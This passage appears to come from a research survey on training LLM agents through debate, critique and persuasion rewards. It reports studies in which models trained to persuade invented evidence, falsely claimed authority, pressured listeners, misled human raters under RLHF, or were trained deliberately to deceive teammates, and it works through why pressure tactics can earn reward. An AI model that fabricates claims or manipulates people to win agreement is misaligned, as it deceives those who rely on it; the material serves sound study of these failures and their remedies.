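In the earlier example with three identical agents, each began with weight 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so p was 0.6. Suppose each now adds one unit of critique and on average places 0.8 of it on the correct answer. Then δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the average belief rises by 0.2/(5 + 1 + 3), from 0.600 to 0.622. With the same δ, the second round adds only 0.015, because each agent has accumulated more weight. The final vote also helps less as the agents' answers grow more alike. In the bound that Liu and colleagues derive, five agents' votes with a correlation of 0.5 count about as much as the votes of 1.7 independent agents.

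The tests used teams of five copies of a model on four sets of mathematics problems. The baseline models were trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems alone. The self-debate figures are for the version that pairs the most common answers.

| Model | Baseline: vote before debate | Baseline: after debate | Self-debate: vote before debate | Self-debate: after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
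| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

For the largest model, accuracy after debate rose by 8.0 percentage points. Better first answers account for 2.5 of these points, and the rest came from discussion, which now raised accuracy instead of slightly lowering it. But on MATH500, the easiest of the four sets, debate still lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 87.0% to 85.9%.

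The first-stage reward depends only on whether a solution is correct, not on whether it later convinces the model. The method therefore trains an agent to recognize good arguments, and any skill in making them is a by-product.

### Rewarding the critic without an answer key

All of this relies on knowing which answers are right, but tasks such as creative writing have no answer key. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026) replaces the answer key with the agents' own judgments. Its method, CoNL, gives four copies of a model different personas, such as "skeptical reviewer". Each copy writes a solution, compares the others' solutions in pairs and criticizes them. Each copy then revises or defends its own solution, and all four compare the results again. A statistical model turns each round of comparisons into a score for every solution.

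A critic's reward is the sum, over the agents it criticized, of

max(0, final score − initial score).

In one example, a critic agent pointed out a counting error, and the solution's score rose from 0.43 to 0.71 after revision, so the critic received a reward of 0.28. In another, a critic wrongly criticized a correct proof. The score fell from 0.82 to 0.80, and the critic received no reward.

The critic also lost nothing, since the formula never goes below zero. Every critic of an improved solution receives the full increase, even if only one of them found the error. The scores are relative, so no critic earns anything if all the solutions improve equally.

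Agents also earn a reward for their own solution's final score and another for agreeing with the majority in the final comparisons. The critic's reward counts twice as much as either of these. The first round of comparisons earns no reward, because an agent could otherwise profit by rating a solution low at first so that it appears to improve later.

Sui and Hooi tested CoNL on mathematics, science and programming problems whose answers they knew but did not use in training. Qwen3-8B trained with CoNL scored 87.1% on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 78.8% when the conversation instead rewarded agreement with the majority answer. Removing the critic's reward lowered CoNL's score to 83.5%. Critique and revision corrected 82.4% of initially wrong DeepMath solutions and made 3.1% of initially right ones wrong. On the harder AIME 2025 competition problems, these rates were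 41.2% and 9.4%.

The models were trained on unlabelled problems from the same benchmarks, so the rates may be lower on new problems. The method has also not yet been shown to work where it is most needed. Peer approval tracked correctness in mathematics, where agents can check each other's steps, but in essays it may reflect little more than shared taste.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Besides arguing, an agent can help its partners by indicating how much to rely on its replies. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, train this skill through collaborative self-play. One agent passes a factual question to two helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia, and the other can search PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Each helper may search, then either answers or hedges to mark its reply as uncertain. The first agent uses the replies to give the final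 answer.

All the agents share one reward, which is the final answer's word overlap with the reference answer minus a small penalty for each search. No one labels individual hedges as right or wrong. Confidence matters because the first agent has to choose between conflicting replies.

Eisenstein and colleagues analyse a simplified game in which a helper either searches and answers confidently, or guesses and hedges. Suppose that on a medical question, the PubMed helper is right 90% of the time after searching and the Wikipedia helper is right 40% of the time. Both are right 35% of the time when they guess, and each search carries a penalty of 0.1.

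| PubMed helper | Wikipedia helper | Correct final answers | PubMed helper's reward | Wikipedia helper's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Hedges | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Searches | Searches | 65% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Hedges | Searches | 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Hedges | Hedges | 35% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If both helpers answer confidently, the first agent can't tell which to believe and picks at random, so accuracy falls from 90% to 65%. The Wikipedia helper therefore does best by hedging, and the first row is the only stable outcome. When the two search tools are about equally good, the game may have two stable outcomes, and the first agent can no longer tell from a confident answer which helper had the better tool.

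Training generates many conversations for each question and keeps good ones for the model to imitate. A lucky guess could be mistaken for a good strategy, so the program first groups conversations by their sequence of actions, such as one helper searching and the other hedging. It picks the sequence with the highest average reward, then the best conversation within it. With Gemma 2 9B, the trained agents became better at deciding when to search and at expressing uncertainty. These improvements also appeared on two sets of questions outside the training data and when the model worked alone.

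### Credit, ground truth and unfamiliar partners

| Method | Who gains when a partner corrects itself | Does training need known answers? | Partners in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPoRL | The partner, and agents that spoke before the change | Yes, to train the verifier | Agents with the same kind of training |
| Strategic risk aversion | Depends on the task's reward | Depends on the task's reward | Separately trained Qwen models and an untuned Llama |
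| Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning | Only the listener | Yes | Copies of the same model |
| CoNL | The reviser and its critics, if peers rate the revision higher | No | Copies with different personas |
| Collaborative self-play | The whole group, if the final answer improves | Yes | Copies with different tools; also tested alone |

MAPoRL and CoNL give a speaker the most direct reason to change a partner's mind. In CoNL, a critic's reward depends entirely on the group's opinion, so a persuasive but mistaken criticism can earn a reward if it fools the other agents. A group reward weakens the link between reward and individual contribution, because a helper earns the same whether it or its partner supplied the answer. Rewarding only the listener avoids both problems but gives agents no direct reason to explain themselves well.

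Only Qu and colleagues paired trained agents with a model that had no such training, and only their method, of the five, deliberately exposes agents to a hostile partner. The habits that the other four methods teach may depend on what an agent's partners have learned. For example, an agent trained through collaborative self-play has reason to prefer a confident reply to a hedged one because its training partners hedge when they are unsure. The same preference would lead the agent to accept wrong answers from a partner that always sounds confident.

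## What do agents learn when persuasion itself is rewarded?

MAPoRL and similar methods base an agent's reward on whether answers are correct, or at least on whether other agents judge them correct. A persuasion reward instead rises whenever the partner moves toward the agent's claim, whether or not the claim is true. An agent can therefore earn as much for moving its partner from a right answer to a wrong one as for the reverse.

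In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader and measured how often it could talk other models out of correct beliefs. It succeeded 83% of the time against Qwen-14B and 79% against Llama-3.1-8B, but only 25% against GPT-4o-mini. Training the persuader in stages (a curriculum) raised its success rate against GPT-4o-mini to 38%. During training, the persuader increasingly fabricated citations and falsely claimed authority.

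High success rates don't show how much the persuader learned, because some partners can be persuaded by almost anything. In tests by Tan and colleagues, which used scripted messages and different questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 96.7% of its correct exam answers. The drift in tactics is better evidence of what the persuader learned, and another group has measured a similar drift in detail.

### Inventing evidence to win a conviction

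To reliably count the claims a persuader invents, researchers need to know exactly what evidence it has. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) turned 1,221 trials from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into games for two language models. One plays a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence. The other plays a juror and reports its probability of convicting after each of the prosecutor's three messages.

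The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models from 2025, and the juror was the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 2026. The prosecutor's reward was

juror's final belief − juror's initial belief + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score only encourages the model to lay out its reasoning and claims correctly. A prosecutor that moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 gains 0.8 from the change, whether it used the listed evidence or invented a witness. It argues for conviction in every game. Unlike a persuader trained for debate before a judge, it has no opponent to expose an invention.

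Training made both prosecutors much more persuasive. With a "stubborn" juror, whose belief starts at 0.1, Qwen3-4B raised that belief by an average of 0.49 before training and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After training, both models raised it by an average of 0.86, to about 0.96. With an average that high, the juror's verdicts can hardly have depended on how strong each case was.

An auditing model checked the transcripts for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Some of these 11 distort the facts by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. Others pressure the juror, for example by making threats or impersonating an authority. After 100 training steps, the prosecutors used over 25% more distinct misaligned strategies per game and invented more than four times as many claims. With the stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

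Training with a juror that was harder to persuade led to more false information. Qwen3-4B used false information in 73% of games after training with a neutral juror, which starts at 0.5, and in almost all games after training with the stubborn one. The behavior also carried over to tasks outside the training data, in which the model tried to interest a buyer in viewing a house or advised a patient on nutrition. Qwen3-8B more than doubled its invented claims in these tasks.

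The count of invented claims is stronger evidence than the count of pressure tactics because the auditor could check each claim against the list of evidence. The pressure tactics include "belief coercion", which covers even openly urging the juror to update its belief, a mild form of coercion. The same model served as both auditor and juror, so it may have missed the same problems in both roles.

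Wei and colleagues then looked at which strategies the reward favours. In 8,800 conversations, they measured whether the juror was more convinced by the end when a given strategy appeared, after removing average differences between models, instructions and cases. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive associations, but legitimate strategies such as logical appeals were also positively associated. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so training can strengthen whichever effective strategies the model finds most easily.

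These are correlations, and the published formula doesn't adjust for argument length. Zhao and colleagues found that even meaningless padding made a message more persuasive. Longer speeches also have room for more strategies of every kind, which could explain part of the pattern.

### Deception or mistake?

An invented claim is deceptive only if the agent treats it as false. To test whether the models did, Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked once while showing the models only the case and its evidence, and once after replaying the conversation that led to the claim.

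If a model rejects a claim it made itself, it can tell the claim is false, which suggests deception. Accepting the claim more likely indicates a hallucination, a falsehood the model didn't recognise as one. Wei and colleagues found evidence of both. Invented claims from later in training were easier to recognise, so they had become more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognising the same invented claims, and they made more errors when playing the prosecutor than when not.

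Poor recognition doesn't fully explain the invented claims. The researchers also trained prosecutors to recognise such claims while still rewarding them for persuasion. These prosecutors became almost perfect at recognising invented claims, but used about as many misaligned strategies as prosecutors without the extra training. This is the experiment's clearest sign of deception, although recognising collected examples isn't quite the same as recognising one's own latest invention. Other prosecutors received definitions of the acceptable and misaligned strategies. Their written reasoning showed that they knew which strategies to avoid, but they still used them in their messages.

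Some researchers deliberately train AI systems to deceive. In *GOODLIAR*, Kim and Cho use reinforcement learning to generate deceptive arguments that change a model's beliefs about mathematical or philosophical truths. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant joins three people in a trivia game and secretly works against them. It learns to predict how their trust in each teammate changes, then uses these predictions to steer the group toward worse decisions. The assistant harmed the team with both of the trust models the researchers tried. These experiments show that training can produce effective deceivers, but only experiments like that of Wei and colleagues can show whether deception appears when researchers don't train for it.

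### Anticipating a partner's objections

Persuasion training can also make a model's style more reasonable. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models to argue for controversial claims from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. The name stands for "Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader", where theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think. The persuader first lists three likely objections to its claim. A separate classifier then reads the conversation and predicts how strongly the partner agrees with each objection. The persuader receives the objections and predictions before it writes.

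After each exchange, the partner rates both the claim and its opposite from 0 to 4. Its agreement score is

S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8.

If S rises, the persuader earns the rise divided by how far S was from 1, which is full agreement. If S falls, the persuader loses the fall divided by the earlier S. For example, a partner that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has S = 0.25. If it then rates both 2, S rises to 0.5 and the reward is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. Another rise of the same size, from 0.5 to 0.75, earns 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The formula has no term for whether the argument is true or sound.

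The table gives the average rise in agreement over three sets of topics, in points out of 100. Every persuader trained by reinforcement learning had Qwen2.5-7B as its partner.

| Persuader | With Qwen2.5-7B | With Llama-3.1-8B | With Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning alone | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
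| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reinforcement learning alone | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the Qwen persuader better with its training partner but worse with Phi-4, so some of what it learned worked only on certain listeners. Adding predictions about the partner's views restored its performance with Phi-4. Across all three partners, ToMAP using Qwen2.5-3B raised agreement by 17.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the much larger GPT-4o. The predictions did not help without training. When they were added to the untrained Qwen model's instructions, its result with Qwen2.5-7B went from 8.4 to 8.2.

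Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the persuaders' strategies. Compared with the untrained model, ToMAP more often sought common ground, conceded points and answered objections before the partner raised them. It also used slightly more evidence and relied less on emotional rhetoric, social appeals and authority. Bozdag and colleagues, by contrast, found a drift toward authority.

The two findings may not conflict, because the labels describe a message's style rather than its accuracy. An invented statistic could still count as evidence, and ToMAP's persuaders had no fixed list of facts to check it against. The experiment shows that the persuaders argued more effectively, but it does not show whether they were honest.

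*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader with rewards based on its partner's beliefs during the conversation, which are probed in a separate pass, as well as on the outcome. The persuader learned on its own to find out what its partner thought before arguing, and it outperformed persuaders rewarded only for the outcome. An honest tutor also benefits from finding out what a student thinks, so this habit isn't evidence of manipulation.

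### Persuading without a false statement

Cheng and You train persuaders using Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the earlier example of agent B's lenient test. The table compares that test with B's other options over 100 answers, 20 of them correct. Agent A accepts any answer that is at least 50% likely to be correct.

| What B reveals | A's belief that the answer is correct | Answers A accepts | Wrong answers among them |
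|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% in every case | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly which answers are correct | 100% in 20 cases, 0% in 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The result of the lenient test | 50% in 40 cases, 0% in 60 | 40 | 20 |

B can't get more than 40 acceptances from a rational listener. A's beliefs after the test must average 20% across all 100 cases, the same as its belief before the test. This condition is called Bayes plausibility. The lenient test meets it because 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0% = 20%. If A reached 50% in more than 40 cases, the average would exceed 20%.

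A listener that doesn't know how the speaker selected its evidence lacks this protection. Suppose A thinks an answer is 50% likely to be correct, and B has run four independent checks. Two support the answer, each multiplying its odds by 1.5, and two count against it, each dividing the odds by 1.5. Seeing all four results would leave A at 50%. If B reports only the two favourable results and A assumes there were no others, the odds rise from 1 to 2.25 and A's belief rises to 69%, although both reports are true.

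In training, a sender model receives the facts of a situation and writes a message to a receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, which then chooses a stance. The sender's reward is its payoff from that stance minus its expected payoff without a message. This training made Llama-3.2-3B about as persuasive as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other receivers. Cheng and You take this as evidence that models can learn to select information effectively.

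They also measure how informative each message is, using the mutual information between the message and the facts given the conversation so far. This is roughly how much the message would help an observer work out the facts. It doesn't measure honesty, because a sender that always stated the opposite of the truth would be as informative as an honest one to an observer who knew it did this.

The reward doesn't enforce honesty either. The theory shows how selective disclosure can persuade when B must report the test result truthfully, but a language model trained as the sender can write anything, and its reward depends only on the receiver's stance. The receiver is also an imperfect stand-in for a rational listener. In a check with 45 people and 149 transcripts, Cheng and You found that its beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts, but the same Llama model gave way to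 almost any message in tests by Tan and colleagues.

### Training on human approval

Chatbot developers can encourage persuasion without explicitly rewarding it. With RLHF, people may approve of a wrong answer because the argument for it is convincing, and their approval rewards the model for persuading them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models of the time, Llama-2-7B for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming.

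For the questions, one reward imitated human ratings for this task, and another imitated general ratings from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people tended to write. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers after seeing the model's argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

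| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

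After training, the models' answers and programs were hardly more correct, but people approved of them more often. With task-specific ratings, readers chose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because readers used their full three minutes with both the untrained and trained models, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

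The question-answering model invented evidence even before training, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it offered convincing false statistics, quoted selectively from the passage and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

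When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior. The experiment shows both selective and fabricated evidence, but it doesn't establish deception because it doesn't show that the models treated their own claims as false.

### Persuasion training and factual accuracy

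The largest experiments on persuading people concern political opinions, which usually have no correct answer, but researchers can still check the factual claims in the arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model. They rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used GPT-4o to help check 466,769 factual claims, and its accuracy ratings on a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

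To make the AI more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method selects replies without changing the model that writes them.

Selecting among candidate replies raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models also made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points, without significantly raising persuasion. In commercial models, selection raised persuasion by only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were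 more alike.

Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence also worked, changing opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. But under this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that combining the most effective options would change opinions by 15.9 points. Such an AI would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

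False claims may be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to fabricate information, it didn't become more persuasive. That is weak evidence by itself, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no positive association with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. These results show that the models argued effectively but lost some accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the models treated their false claims as false.

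### Why AI outperformed expert persuaders

The 2025 results suggest that a model that can quickly write many factual claims might out-persuade skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They instructed the models to provide information and did not report training them for persuasion. Ordinary crowd workers could earn a bonus of up to £10, while the other human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues themselves.

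| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they used more words and made more factual claims, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive.

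When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost its advantage and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limit, its conversations had as many turns as before but contained about 12 factual claims instead of 37. The people it talked to also found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less. Because the limit changed speed and length together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

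Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made only about 4.6 afterwards, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. These results show that persuasion increases with the amount of apparent evidence, but they don't show that the persuaders were deceptive or that people responded to good reasons.

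In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more in donations than professional canvassers. After a conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised funds for. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

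## Can a reward for correct answers still teach manipulation?

A joint-correctness reward gives an agent no reason to argue for an answer it knows is wrong. But the reward depends only on the partner's final answer, not on how the agent persuaded it. If agent A convinces agent B that the shirt cost $100 by citing a pricing guide that doesn't exist, A gets the same reward as if it had shown the calculation.

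Manipulation can therefore spread during training without any intention behind it, as long as it earns more on average than honest argument.

### When pressure earns more than argument

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose agent A's reward rises by 0.2 when it convinces agent B of the right answer and falls by 0.2 when it convinces B of a wrong one, as in the two-agent example for MAPoRL. Honest argument changes B's answer half the time. A pressure tactic, such as claiming that every expert agrees, changes it 80% of the time. A is right in 60 of 100 disagreements but can't tell which ones.

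With honest argument, A convinces B of 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which earns 6 − 4 = 2 in total, or 0.020 per disagreement. With pressure, it convinces B of 48 right answers and 32 wrong ones and earns 9.6 − 6.4 = 3.2, or 0.032 per disagreement. The tactic raises A's average reward by 0.012, even though it talks B into 12 more wrong answers. If A is right with probability q, the gain from using pressure is

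(0.8 − 0.5) × 0.2 × (2q − 1),

which is positive whenever A is right more than half the time.

This assumes that honest argument works equally well for right and wrong answers. If B can judge arguments, those for right answers should succeed more often. Suppose honest argument convinces B 70% of the time when A is right and 20% when A is wrong. At q = 0.6, honest argument still changes B's answer in 50 of 100 disagreements, but A earns 0.068 per disagreement, about twice what it earns from pressure.

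| How often A is right | Honest argument, B can't judge it | Honest argument, B can judge it | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| 80% | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| 95% | 0.090 | 0.131 | 0.144 |

Even when B is discerning, pressure earns A more reward once A is right more than about 86% of the time. B's judgment helps A mainly by rejecting its wrong answers, and a very reliable agent gives few of them. But B also rejects some correct arguments, and pressure gets B to accept more of those answers.

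### What a co-trained partner would learn

One reply is that B's reward depends on being correct, so co-training should teach it to discount tactics that mislead it. B would gain from doing so. Suppose A is right in 60 of 100 disagreements and B is right in the other 40. If B gives in to pressure 80% of the time, regardless of who is right, it ends up right in 56. If it judges honest arguments as in the table, it ends up right in 74.

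But if A only applies pressure, B does best by always giving in, because it is then right in 60 cases instead of 40. Both agents would earn more if A gave reasons and B judged them. They may never learn to do this, because A gains nothing from honest argument while B accepts everything, and B has nothing to judge while A gives no reasons. This resembles the babbling equilibrium in cheap talk, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone.

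Models can learn to judge what others say when the reward targets that skill. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out which players secretly belonged to the opposing team. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in the game Avalon and from about 46% to 65% in Werewolf. The model improved most when it had more evidence, such as several days of accusations and votes. This leaves open whether the skill would hold up against speakers that learn to get around it.

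Feedback about outcomes can also discourage a listener from asking for evidence. *PROVE* (2026) studies agents that review each other's work over many episodes. In one example, an agent rejected a peer's work and then learned that the work was correct. Before training, the agent concluded that rejecting it had been a mistake. But an agent that has seen no evidence can be right to withhold approval, even if the work turns out to be correct.

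After training with verified evidence, no agent in that test sequence accepted work without seeing the log in any of ten episodes. A trained agent still withheld acceptance when paired with an untrained agent that accepted work without evidence. Listeners can therefore learn caution that carries over to an unfamiliar partner, but this training rewarded using evidence as well as reaching correct outcomes.

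### What an agent gains by knowing when it is unsure

In the illustration, A can't tell when it is right. An agent with accurate confidence could argue for its answer only when it is probably right and yield otherwise. Suppose A is confident in 50 of the 100 disagreements and is right in 45 of those. In the other 50, it is unsure and is right in 15. It is still right in 60 overall.

If A uses pressure only when it is confident, it earns an average of 0.064 per disagreement over all 100 disagreements, twice what it would earn by using pressure every time. It also gains by adopting B's answer when B is probably right. A shared reward for correctness therefore does teach A to stop using pressure when it would do the most damage.

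Knowing when it is right doesn't teach A to argue honestly in the disagreements where it still uses pressure. A is right in 90% of those disagreements, which is above the 86% threshold. Pressure still earns slightly more there than honest argument, which would earn 0.040 if B can't judge it and 0.061 if B can.

### Where these protections fail

A partner that isn't learning can't become harder to fool, so training against a fixed model may reward A for exploiting any weakness that model has. A weaker partner may be unable to check A's steps even if it learns. B may also have learned to ignore A's claims about experts, so that they do no harm during training, but those claims could still mislead another model or a person who meets A later and hasn't learned to ignore them.

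Both protections also need a reward that tracks the truth. Park and colleagues' verifier classified 91% of GSM8K solutions correctly. If its mistakes were random, they would only reduce the gain from pressure in the illustration from 0.012 to about 0.010. Systematic mistakes are more serious. They trained the verifier on solutions from a model before its collaborative training, and the verifier may be less accurate on messages that the collaborative training has shaped to score well.

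If the verifier gives a polished wrong answer a high score, both agents get a higher reward when A persuades B to accept it. A wrong answer key has the same effect. If the key lists $96 for the shirt when the correct answer is $100, arguing honestly for $100 lowers both agents' rewards, and co-training gives B no reason to object.

Rewarding correct answers can't protect against manipulation when a question has no checkable answer, such as which of two essays is better. The reward must then come from the judgment of people or other agents. A persuasive message can change that judgment, so in practice the agent is rewarded for persuading them.

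### Crewmates that made up evidence

The most direct evidence of agents lying to lead others to a true answer comes from a text version of the game Among Us. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to play it. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while a secret imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, and then they all vote on whom to eject.

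Between messages, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. Write B for the sum of the probabilities that they give to the true imposter. The crewmate that has just spoken earns

B after the message − B before the message.

If a message raises the probability that each of three crewmates assigns to the imposter from 0.3 to 0.5, the speaker receives a reward of 0.6. Casting suspicion on an innocent player usually lowers the reward because it shifts probability away from the imposter. The researchers also trained the crewmates to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard.

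The trained crewmates still lied. Sarkar and colleagues write that the crewmates often "simply make up evidence" and say whatever will convince the others to eject the real imposter. In one sample, Yellow finds Purple's body in room (2,0). Green then mentions a body in room (1,0) and claims that Red killed Blue. Blue, who is alive, then accuses Red as well. The crewmates vote out Red, who is the imposter.

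These crewmates still made false claims under a reward for true beliefs, but that doesn't show that the reward taught them to lie. Sarkar and colleagues give examples of false statements but don't count them before and after training, and the untrained model also made things up. They say it is unclear whether the models were too small to recall what they had seen. Green seems likely to have been confused, since a player trying to deceive others probably wouldn't name a victim who was about to speak.

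The reward for speaking also made a relatively small difference to results. Crewmates trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained on game rewards alone, but much of that improvement came from training them to listen.

When all the crewmates trained together, they also sometimes converged on a convention of staying silent and voting out whoever spoke. This gave them nearly perfect win rates at first, although an imposter that knew the convention could easily have avoided it. The reward had trained them to identify the imposter without discussing the evidence. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate frozen, but that crewmate could never learn to discount the speakers' tactics.

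### When the reward discourages honest evidence

A reward based on partners' beliefs can also penalize true statements. In Among Us, a crewmate that truthfully reports something in the imposter's favour makes the others less suspicious of the imposter, and so loses reward. It earns more by leaving the observation out, which can mislead its partners even though it says nothing false.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed CoSIR, the method in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, to address both problems. A team must choose the option with the highest total rating, but each agent sees only part of the table. After each message, a program calculates the probability of the correct option given what each listener now knows. If a rating raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it counts as one bit of information for each of them,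 or two bits in total.

A fabricated rating that had the same effect would also score two bits. Chen and colleagues therefore reward only statements that are correct and that the speaker has evidence for. A lucky guess gets no information reward, and a fabricated rating also incurs a penalty.

The opposite problem arises when the best option has one poor rating. Suppose reporting this rating first lowers the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/8 for both listeners. The raw score would be −2 bits, and an agent trained on it would learn to withhold the rating, although its partners need it to work out the totals. Chen and colleagues do not give negative information rewards for statements the speaker can support.

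With this training, three small models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families disclosed more of their private evidence. They also improved on all seven collaboration tasks they had not trained on, and had higher combined scores than models trained only on the team's final outcome.

### Poor messages in successful conversations

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every participant in a conversation and gave each participant a single reward at the end. They found that a poor message could receive credit if the conversation ended well. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the developers wanted.

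Most of the poor messages in their experiments had faults of form, such as repeating the game's instructions or mixing languages, and were not lies that led to a correct answer. To prevent them, the researchers first trained the model on good conversations, including Werewolf games played by human experts. They also stopped training early if quality collapsed. During training, GPT-5 checked whether each message sounded natural, contained some reasoning and followed the right format, and a message that failed received no reward for its turn. Without these measures, training failed. None of the checks tested whether a claim was true, so a well-written fabrication could pass them all.

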